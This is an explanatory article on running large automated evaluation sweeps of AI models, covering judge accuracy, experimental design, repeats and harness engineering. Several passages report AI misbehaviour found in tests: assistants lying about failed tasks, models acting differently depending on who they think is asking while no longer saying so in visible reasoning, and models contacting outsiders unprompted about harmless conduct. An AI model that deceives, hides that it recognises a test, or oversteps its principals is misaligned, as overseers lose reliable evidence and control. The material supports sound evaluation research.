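# Large automated evaluation sweeps of AI systems and the screening of their results for anomalies

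## What an evaluation sweep is

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which evaluators give the system an input, such as a question or a situation to act in, and apply a scoring rule to what it does. An evaluation sweep is a large batch of these tests over a planned set of settings. Software runs many AI systems through many scenarios, scores every attempt automatically, and searches the results for anything unexpected. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators run their own as a check on the developers.

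A sweep has five steps:

1. Choose the configurations: which models to test, with which settings, on which scenarios, and how many times.
2. Run them. A program known as a harness launches every attempt and saves a record of it.
3. Score them. A piece of code or another AI model gives each attempt a mark.
4. Screen the results. The evaluators search the scores and the saved records for anything that departs from what they expected.
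5. Confirm. Somebody checks each oddity, usually with a close reading and fresh runs, before anybody reports it as a finding.

Official guidance covers the early steps of a sweep more fully than the late ones. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, introduces a draft with parts on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It says that such evaluations cannot meet every evaluation objective. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, also covers debugging and tells evaluators to read the records of failed or odd attempts. But it excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain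 way. Anyone who wants to test whether an assistant lies, or to interpret a strange result, has to look elsewhere, mostly to research papers and tool documentation.

### The vocabulary in one example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant lies to users. It has three candidate models and three scaffolds. A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that turns a language model into an agent, a system that can take actions. One scaffold offers plain chat, another adds a web browser, and the third lets the assistant keep notes and check its own drafts. Each pairing of a model with a scaffold is a configuration, so there are nine. Configurations can also differ in reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and system prompt (the model's standing instructions), but the company keeps both the same.

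The company writes 100 scenarios. In one of them, a user asks whether the assistant has finished backing up some files, and the backup has failed. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the harness runs every configuration on every scenario ten times, for a total of 9,000 runs. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. Another model, called the judge, reads each transcript and uses a written rubric to decide whether the assistant lied. The company might also use a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a specified pattern, such as remarks in which the assistant recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

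The results fill a table with nine cells, each covering 1,000 runs. Suppose the judge marks about 6% of runs as lies in eight cells and 12% in the cell for model B with the browser. The 12% cell gets a flag, meaning it needs checking. It counts as an anomaly if it differs from a stated expectation by more than chance would explain. It is not yet a finding, because the judge may be bad at reading transcripts full of web pages.

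Terms vary between publications. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a scenario a "task", a run a "trial" and whatever does the scoring a "grader". Many papers call a run a "rollout". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" broadly enough to include judges. Anthropic's guide also calls the state of the world at the end of a run the "outcome". If an assistant writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In a test of lying, most of the evidence comes from differences between the transcript and the outcome.

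### What the judge gets wrong

Suppose careful human readers read all 9,000 transcripts and found lies in 180. The base rate, which is the frequency of the behaviour among all runs, is then 2%. Suppose also that the judge flags 90% of the transcripts with lies and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge clears the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant lied | 162 | 18 | 180 |
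| Assistant did not lie | 441 | 8,379 | 8,820 |
| Total | 603 | 8,397 | 9,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real cases that the judge flags, here 162 out of 180, or 90%. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,379 out of 8,820, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here only 162 out of 603, or 27%. Although the judge classifies about 95% of all runs correctly, nearly three in four of its flags are false alarms.

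The reason is that honest runs are so numerous that a small error rate among them swamps the real lies. In general

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With the same judge, precision would be 82% at a base rate of 20% and about 3.5% at a base rate of 0.2%. Precision measured in one sweep is therefore a poor estimate of precision in another where the behaviour is rarer.

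The errors also distort comparisons between cells. If the judge is equally accurate everywhere, the flag rates of 6% and 12% correspond to real lying rates of about 1.2% and 8.2%, a nearly sevenfold difference that appears in the table as a twofold one. Alternatively, model B may lie no more than the rest. If its real rate were also 1.2%, a drop in the judge's specificity from 95% to 89% on browser transcripts would be enough to produce the 12% flag rate. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

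The same arithmetic applies to a scanner. It depends on a human reader being able to tell which runs contain a lie, and it does not cover construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check judges and scanners against human labels on a representative sample. That is sound advice, but a rare behaviour requires labelling many more transcripts. A representative sample of 200 transcripts from this sweep would contain about four lies, far too few to measure sensitivity.

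### Estimation and discovery

Evaluators run sweeps to estimate a quantity they defined in advance, or to discover behaviour that nobody predicted. Anthropic publishes an open-source tool for each purpose.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for estimating how often and how severely a behaviour appears. A researcher describes one behaviour, and the software generates many scenarios to test for it. Anthropic released results for four behaviours on 16 models, with 100 runs in each set of tests and three repetitions. A run counted as positive when the judge scored the presence of the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. The rate depends on the file that describes the behaviour and its settings, so Anthropic advises citing that file along with the rate.

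Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a discovery tool in which an auditor model takes a short written instruction and improvises a long conversation with the system under test. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, from deception of the user to a catch-all for anything misaligned, and researchers use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. The starter set has 111 instructions on varied themes. The same post warns that a model's overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because they average over many scenarios that were not designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Comparisons between models are generally more informative.

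One big sweep usually can't both measure one behaviour precisely and search for many others, mainly because the budget is limited. Suppose a single configuration lies in 2% of runs. If evaluators use 1,000 runs to test only for lying, their estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, treating the runs as independent. If they spread the same 1,000 runs evenly over 50 kinds of bad behaviour, lying gets 20 runs, and the chance of seeing no lie at all is about two in three. But a sweep that tests only for lying can miss other bad behaviour. For example, an assistant that quietly deletes files will score perfectly on a rubric about lying if it is honest about the deletion.

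Flexibility also makes results harder to compare. Petri's auditor pursues promising lines of questioning and drops unproductive ones. This helps it find problems, but it means that two models no longer face the same test, and the count of bad conversations partly reflects how hard the auditor pushed.

Errors by the judge also matter differently in a search for new behaviour than in an estimate. In a search, people reread the flagged transcripts anyway, so false positives take up their time, but a case the judge misses will probably stay missed. An estimate can still be reliable despite many errors of both kinds if someone has measured how common they are.

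A sensible compromise is to explore first and measure afterwards. While running Petri, Anthropic's researchers noticed models in fictional companies trying to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. They read transcripts from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four factors that might drive the behaviour, and designed controlled experiments that varied them. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The experiments were necessary because, as Dubois and colleagues put it, exploration alone does not establish rigorous evidence. Anyone who searches enough cells will find a few that look strange by chance, so statisticians track the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

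### From single answers to agents

An early large sweep was HELM, which a Stanford group first released in 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, with up to seven metrics for each scenario: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The tests covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. A HELM scenario is a task in a given domain and language and contains many questions, so it is close to what most people now call a benchmark.

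HELM's main contribution was to raise the share of core scenarios on which the average model had been evaluated from 17.9% to 96%. Before HELM, some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same scenarios. HELM also gave every model the same style of prompt. Its extra metrics revealed problems that accuracy alone would have hidden. One model, TNLG v2, scored 72.6% on a set of questions about stories but only 38.9% when the testers perturbed the inputs, for instance with typing errors.

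Even when a model only had to read a prompt and give an answer, the choice of settings could decide the result. The model OPT scored 79.1% on a multiple-choice test when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, not much better than guessing, when the answers appeared together in one prompt after five worked examples.

Agents have many more such settings. An agent works in a loop, calling tools, changing files or databases and reacting to the results, so an early mistake can affect every later step. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that prompt formats, inference settings and execution context "are part of what is being measured", and that a failure may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken harness. The choice of scaffold alone multiplies the number of combinations to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026)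 draws on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which listed 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, that comes to almost 45,000 runs.

Evaluators no longer fill such tables completely. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 agent runs across 54 models and 13 scaffolds, which would make 702 pairs even before accounting for reasoning effort or choice of benchmark. Some of the scaffolds serve only one benchmark, and many combinations are missing because agent evaluations are expensive. For these reasons, coverage has become less complete since HELM.

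The records have grown even faster than the tables. HELM used 12.2 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on 17.4 million queries, or about 700 tokens a query. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 2.5 billion tokens for 21,730 agent runs, or about 115,000 a run. That is more than a hundred times the HELM figure, though it covers every call to the model, and agents often resend earlier text, so a human would have somewhat less to read. In an example evaluation of 400 runs on hacking tasks, Dubois and colleagues allowed each run up to 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator could look at a HELM answer in seconds, but nobody can read thousands of agent transcripts in full, so screening by machine has become a separate step.

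### Evaluators in 2026

Governments and companies now rely on this work more than its methods may justify. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, partly to verify a slowdown in development. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defines what a rigorous audit involves.

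Evaluators acknowledge that their results have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions that reach much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said "It's a mess," explaining that sources of variance are added at each step from a model to a system to several agents together. Neither appears to think the results are worthless. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce ranks evaluation results among the best safety evidence the industry has.

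Evaluation awareness worries them more. Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. Its researchers ran a sweep over a single setting, keeping the tasks the same and varying only the identity presented to the model. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but answers to AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes mentioned in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so a scanner that searches the reasoning for such remarks would miss any such recognition.

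Evaluators also have very little time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Automation helps somewhat because a harness can run overnight, but people still have to read unusual transcripts and rerun cells with unusual results. Those steps are probably cut short in a four-day evaluation.

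## Choosing the configurations and the number of repeats

The nine configurations in the lying example came from two factors, the model and the scaffold. A factor is anything the evaluators can set, and its possible settings are its levels. Most real sweeps have more factors, such as the version of the model, the reasoning effort, the system prompt, the wording and language of the scenario, and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token. Multiplying the number of levels of each factor gives the number of configurations. Eight models, four scaffolds, three reasoning efforts and five system prompts make 480 configurations, and running each one five times on 20 scenarios takes 48,000 runs. Adding three languages and four wordings would raise the total to 576,000.

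Developers offer different reasoning-effort settings, so "high" on one model need not match "high" on another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) therefore compares effort settings within each model and benchmark, holding the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. Scaffolds can differ too, and *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a comparison of models needs the same scaffold, or an equivalent one, for every model. If each developer uses its own scaffold, the sweep compares whole agents, which is legitimate but answers a different question.

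### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a factor is the change in the result when that factor changes from one level to another, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five scaffold parts, including tool use and reflection (prompting the model to evaluate its own work after each step). The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for two sizes of Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

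| | Tool use alone | Tool use and reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (8B) | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Larger model (70B) | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |

Averaged over the two models, reflection has no effect, but its effects on them differ by 0.144 (the interaction). Ten repeats on the smaller model confirmed that reflection hurts its performance. The larger model's gain is less certain because its figures come from a single pass over 100 questions.

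Many evaluators pick a baseline and vary one factor at a time, which takes only 17 of the 480 configurations in the grid. But this method can't detect interactions between factors. An evaluator who started from the smaller model with tool use alone would measure a change of −0.072 for reflection and +0.085 for the larger model, add both to the baseline score, and predict 0.297 for the larger model with reflection, which actually scored 0.441.

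It is less clear how often this matters. For the smaller model, a formula with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variance among Liu's 32 combinations. Adding the ten pairwise interactions made the formula worse at predicting left-out combinations, because it then had 16 parameters to fit to 32 numbers. This is decent evidence that adding up the main effects works well on average. But much of the variance came from tool use, which raised the mean score from 0.043 to 0.204, and a formula that gets one big effect right can look accurate even if it mispredicts a combination with an unusual score.

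Interactions also affect safety results. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office agents with and without two scaffold components, "skills" and "meta". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the skills component raised task success by 47 points and the meta component by 54, but the interaction was −51, so adding both helped about as much as adding either one alone. In two of the tested model-harness pairings, the interactions for unsafe actions were −27.5 and −21.9 points, because the meta component reduced unsafe actions that the skills component had induced. Testing the skills component alone would have overstated the danger of a product with both.

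### Which part of the grid to run

If evaluators can't afford all 480 configurations, they have to choose some. The table compares the main options for this grid.

| Design | Configurations | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 17 | Each factor's effect at the baseline | All interactions |
| Full grid | 480 | All interactions, given enough runs per cell | Behaviour too rare to appear in a cell's runs |
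| Balanced fraction | 32, after cutting the grid to 256 | Main effects, if interactions are small | Interactions, which it mixes up with main effects |
| Covering array | 40 | A strong problem caused by any two settings | Problems that need three settings |
| Random sample | 40, for example | The average over the grid | Any particular odd cell, 11 times in 12 |
| Adaptive allocation | Varies | Differences that show up early | Cells that look clean at first |

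A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) has five factors, A to E, with two levels each, and runs 16 of the 32 combinations. You can build such a design by coding the two levels as −1 and +1, listing all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and setting E to the product A × B × C × D. The main effect of E then has exactly the same pattern as the four-way interaction of the other factors, so no analysis can separate the two, a problem called aliasing. Each two-way interaction is likewise aliased with a three-way one. Because four-way interactions are usually small, the estimates of the main effects are fairly safe. The researchers used the design only for main effects and studied interactions in a separate follow-up.

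Medical researchers also accept the trade-off of testing only some of the possible combinations. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible versions of a feedback report, in order to screen out ineffective changes before a larger trial.

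Fractional designs work best when the numbers of levels share common factors. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) reviews designs in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears equally often. With 8, 4, 3 and 5 levels, the smallest such design is the full grid of 480 configurations. If the evaluators drop one reasoning effort and one system prompt, the full grid shrinks to 256 configurations and a balanced design needs only 32. This design is weaker than the half-fraction above because it confounds main effects with two-way interactions.

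Covering arrays come from software testing and are designed to find faults rather than measure effects. They include every combination of any two settings (or three, or more) at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four factors of three levels each, in which 10 configurations cover every pair, compared with 81 in the full grid. In the grid of 480, the eight models and five system prompts make 40 pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 40 configurations, and 40 are enough. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 160.

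The case for covering arrays rests on how software fails. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), tests of all pairs would find about 70% of faults in real systems, tests of all triples about 90%, and tests of all six-way combinations every fault in the systems studied. It isn't clear that these figures apply to language models. A software fault usually appears every time its trigger is present, but a model may lie in only 5% of runs, so a single run with the pair of settings that causes the lying could easily show nothing wrong. A bad result also has several possible causes, since each configuration contains six pairs of settings. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may depend on a combination of more settings than the array covers, which is why testers usually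 add random tests.

Some combinations are impossible, for instance when a scaffold works with only one developer's models. Deleting the array rows that contain them may leave other pairs of settings untested, because a deleted row may have been the only one with a particular pair. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) covers methods for building arrays that exclude impossible combinations from the start.

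Random sampling is the simplest option and gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the grid, but it leaves gaps. A random sample of 40 of the 480 configurations would miss about 35% of the pairs of model and system prompt.

Adaptive allocation uses early results to assign the remaining runs. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and warn that adaptive methods take longer in real time. Adaptive methods also give different models different tests, as Petri's auditor does. For a safety sweep, the bigger problem may be that the first pass misses rare behavior. If a cell has a 5% rate of lying and gets 20 runs at the start, there is a 36% chance that it shows no lies and the software assigns the remaining runs to other cells.

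An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance. If they check after every run and stop when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid however often the evaluators check the results.

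### How far minor settings move scores

Evaluators should know how much prompt wording affects results before they leave it out of the grid. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures both how much a model's accuracy varies between prompt templates and how well model rankings agree between templates. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature on prompt wording comes from confusing these two measures.

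Model rankings change easily when the prompt changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) modified prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding quotation marks and blank lines, and found that a single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses, with about 40 prompts per task. A developer could move its own model several places in the ranking by optimising the prompt for that model.

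Scores are usually steadier than rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ran 15 models under differently worded prompts. The typical model's overall score moved by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved several places in the ranking, because scores in the middle were so close that a shift of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough. Close scores probably also explain part of the 63% in Brittlebench, since one swap between neighbours counts as a changed ranking.

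*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that average accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. It also cites a 2024 result in which formatting alone produced a spread of 76 points. I would not treat that figure as typical of current models, but it shows how large the effect can be in the worst case.

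Other settings can matter more than wording. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) say in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that rerunning identical prompts moves a score by 1 to 3 points and that changing the harness can move it by more than 5.

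Rewording a request can also change what an agent does next. *AgentDiff* (2026) rewrote the inputs for all 60 combinations of ten models, three benchmarks and two scaffolds. Rewrites that affected the meaning made the agents' behaviour diverge more deeply than changes in presentation did. Messing therefore requires that alternative wordings keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. Otherwise the wordings measure different things, and the difference is wrongly treated as noise.

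Evaluators who planned five repeats of each scenario can instead run it once in each of five wordings. The average then covers different wordings without extra runs, but the evaluators can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness within a scenario.

Screening designs help when an evaluation is studying the prompt's wording, or when the number of possible prompts is very large. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 candidate prompt components using 21 of the 32,768 possible on/off configurations.

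### More scenarios or more repeats

Once the configurations are fixed, the runs in each cell can go to new scenarios or to repeats of the same ones. Results vary between scenarios, because some tempt the model more than others, and within a scenario, because the model's output is partly random. With S scenarios and R repeats of each,

variance of the mean = (between-scenario variance) ÷ S + (within-scenario variance) ÷ (S × R).

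The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 between scenarios and 0.4 within them, and there is money for 100 runs:

| Scenarios | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.078 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 |

Repeats shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited repeats, 20 scenarios would leave a standard error of 0.067, which is larger than the standard error from running 100 scenarios once each.

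Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with running each question once, running it twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness. At that setting, the model always picks its most likely token. In his example of true/false questions, a question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a question that it would get right 40% of the time becomes one that it always gets wrong. The variance within questions vanishes, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce the variance between questions.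 Setting the temperature to zero also changes the behaviour being tested, and it may not even remove the randomness. Messing cites work in which differences in infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero.

Repeats do make sense when scenarios are expensive to write. The number that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

R = (within-scenario SD ÷ between-scenario SD) × √(cost of writing a scenario ÷ cost of a run),

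where SD is the standard deviation. With the figures above, and a scenario that costs as much as nine runs, the best number is four. But a sweep uses each scenario in every configuration. Spread over 480 configurations, the writing cost nearly vanishes and the best number drops to one. Evaluators still need some repeats, because a scenario run only once tells them nothing about the variance within it.

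Messing recommends estimating these variances with a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to matter, then spending the rest of the budget accordingly. In his safety example, using three prompts and three judges with no repeats reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

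The number of repeats can also differ between tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that allocates repeats across tasks and uses disagreement between runs of the same task when calculating the interval. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per configuration, the method's intervals were narrower than those of a uniform design in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

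### Related scenarios and paired comparisons

The formula above assumes that the scenarios are independent, but many sweeps include translations, paraphrases or several questions about one document. A model that fails one of these will probably fail the others, so 100 related scenarios provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. A clustered standard error corrects for this. For every two results in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the usual variance, so the standard error grows when results in a group tend to deviate in the same direction.

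Miller compared the two calculations on real results. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Another correction is to resample whole groups at random many times and measure how much the average varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

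Repeated runs of the same scenario also form a cluster. Treating the 100 runs from 20 scenarios as independent gives a standard error of 0.050 instead of the correct 0.078, and that mistake alone would produce many false flags.

For comparisons between two configurations, evaluators should use the same scenarios for both and analyse the difference on each one. Hard scenarios are usually hard for both models, so much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. If the two configurations have equal variances and their rates across scenarios have a correlation of ρ,

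variance of the difference = (2 ÷ S) × [between-scenario variance × (1 − ρ) + (within-scenario variance) ÷ R].

With 20 scenarios, five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.110 to 0.071. With 100 scenarios run once each, the standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.060. Pairing requires no extra runs and makes the choice between more scenarios and more repeats matter less.

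The value of repeats depends partly on whether the goal is to estimate accuracy or to compare models. Messing was estimating accuracy, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and found that running each MMLU question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a budget planned from a pilot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on the same questions and concluded that averaging over repeats can make a test much more sensitive. Pairing the results this way cancels most of the differences between questions, and randomness in the answers usually accounts for most of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculates that a typical comparison can detect a difference of 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many repeats.

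The right test depends on the kind of score. For pass/fail results with one run per scenario, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the two models disagree and tests whether the disagreements split evenly. With several repeats, evaluators can average them within each scenario and run a paired t-test on the averages.

These calculations leave out the error from any choice that was the same in every run. If the whole sweep uses one judge and one wording, adding scenarios won't reduce the error from those choices. Messing found that naive standard errors in his safety and ideology examples were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for such choices.

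### Filling in cells nobody ran

Another way to save money is to run part of the grid and predict the rest. Polo, Weber and colleagues, in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's accuracy on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 of them. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates the distribution of a model's scores over many prompts from less than 5% of the combinations of prompt and question. Other methods choose questions during the run. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) matches each question's difficulty to the model's ability, as estimated from its answers so far, and outperforms random selection on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also choose questions adaptively but correct for the uneven selection. Their confidence intervals keep their stated coverage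 in large samples and can be as narrow as those from random sampling while using as few as a fifth of the questions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos go further and predict scores on whole benchmarks. They collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. Two numbers per model, combined with two weights per benchmark, explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models shared. Their method, BenchPress, adds this combination to an overall level for each model and each benchmark. It predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, or 3.93 when it had a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks. When two models were at least five points apart, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

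*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the text of earlier answers and does not require the models to have answered the same questions.

These methods all depend on a new model resembling old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped markedly for models stronger than those in the training data. For those stronger models, few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. They conclude that prediction "fails just when it is most needed". BenchPress has the same weakness. Its error varies about fortyfold between models, and it is unreliable for a model without a close neighbour in the table. It partly addresses this by giving each prediction a risk score. The median error was 1.83 points in the 20% of cells with the lowest risk,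 and evaluators can run the risky cells instead of predicting them.

Predicting skipped cells can hide the anomalies a sweep is looking for, because a prediction assumes that the cell follows the pattern of the others, and an anomaly is a cell that does not. Suppose model B lies in 40% of runs with one particular scaffold, reasoning effort and system prompt, and in 6% everywhere else. If the sweep skips that cell, any of these methods will predict a rate close to 6%, and the risk score may well be low because the neighbouring cells all have similar rates. The published tests don't show how often this happens, since they mostly cover capability benchmarks and report typical errors.

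Predicted results are therefore useful for estimating averages and deciding where to add runs, but they can't rule out unusual behavior in a cell. A sweep meant to find unusual cells should include at least a few runs of every cell. Running each of the 480 configurations ten times, with a different scenario each time, would take 4,800 runs, a tenth of the original plan. In the cell with the 40% lie rate, the ten runs would include at least one lie more than 99% of the time. If that cell's lie rate were 5%, they would include one only 40% of the time.

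## Running the batch and catching faults in the test itself

Once the evaluators have chosen the configurations, the harness runs them and produces thousands of transcripts. Most of this is ordinary software engineering, but mistakes in it can look like discoveries about a model. For example, if the browser keeps crashing, the model will seem incapable, and if the evaluators count crashed runs as runs without a lie, it will also seem unusually honest.

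### What a harness does

In one run from the lying example, model B works with the browser and has to report on a failed backup. The harness waits for a free slot, creates a clean environment and copies the files into it. It starts the agent, records each model call and tool use, and stops the agent if it exceeds the time limit. Then it collects the transcript and the outcome, sends them to the judge and deletes the environment. It does this 9,000 times, with many runs in progress at once.

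Scheduling is difficult because providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. Mitra's harness, Spark-LLM-Eval, divides the allowance equally among its workers. With ten workers and a limit of 10,000 requests a minute, each worker starts with 1,000 permits, uses one for each request and regains them at 1,000 a minute. A worker that runs out waits for more. The workers never need to communicate, but if one finishes early, its share goes unused.

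The order of the runs matters too. If the harness runs all of model A on Monday and all of model B on Tuesday, anything the provider changes overnight will look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the runs spreads the effects of such changes over every cell.

Isolation stops one run from leaving files for the next and keeps the agent away from the scoring code and the correct answers. The harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) offers three levels: no isolation, for quick development; containers, which separate programs on one computer; and virtual machines, which behave like separate computers.

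The log should link every call to its run and record the settings, the number of tokens and how the run ended. Token counts are more useful than dollar costs because prices change. According to Kapoor and Stroebl, the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

When a request fails, a harness usually waits and tries again, with longer waits after repeated failures. It should retry only after faults outside the agent's control. If a model gets stuck in a loop until the time runs out, the harness should record that as a result instead of retrying. If a harness restarts every unsuccessful run once, a model with a 50% success rate will appear to succeed 75% of the time.

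A cache stores the model's responses so that evaluators can change a metric without paying for new calls. Mitra's harness has a replay mode that uses only stored responses and reports an error if one is missing. It finds each response with a key computed from the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum length. This key works for one response per prompt, but if a sweep runs each prompt ten times, all ten repeats have the same key. The evaluators could then get ten copies of one answer and conclude that the model never varies. The key also leaves out reasoning effort, so runs at low and high effort could get the same stored answer. A sweep needs a key that includes the repeat number and every factor under test.

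The worst thing to leave out of the log is exactly which model answered. Evaluators can replace a lost score by marking the transcript again, and can usually replace a lost transcript by repeating the run. But if the provider has since replaced the model, they can't repeat the run, and without that record they can't tell whether an odd result came from the old version, the new one or a mixture. Mitra's harness can save the full configuration alongside the results, which is good practice, but a configuration only shows what the evaluators requested. The log also needs the date and time of each call, the company that served it and any version identifier that came back.

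### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team led from Princeton University published HAL in October 2025, with 21,730 runs over nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. Running a single benchmark one task at a time could take weeks. The team cut this to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, but this made HAL's timings unreliable.

The sweep varies the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. Kapoor and Stroebl surveyed 30 benchmarks and chose nine, covering web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They left out cybersecurity benchmarks because connecting them to the harness was hard. Three of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 12 model settings. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold.

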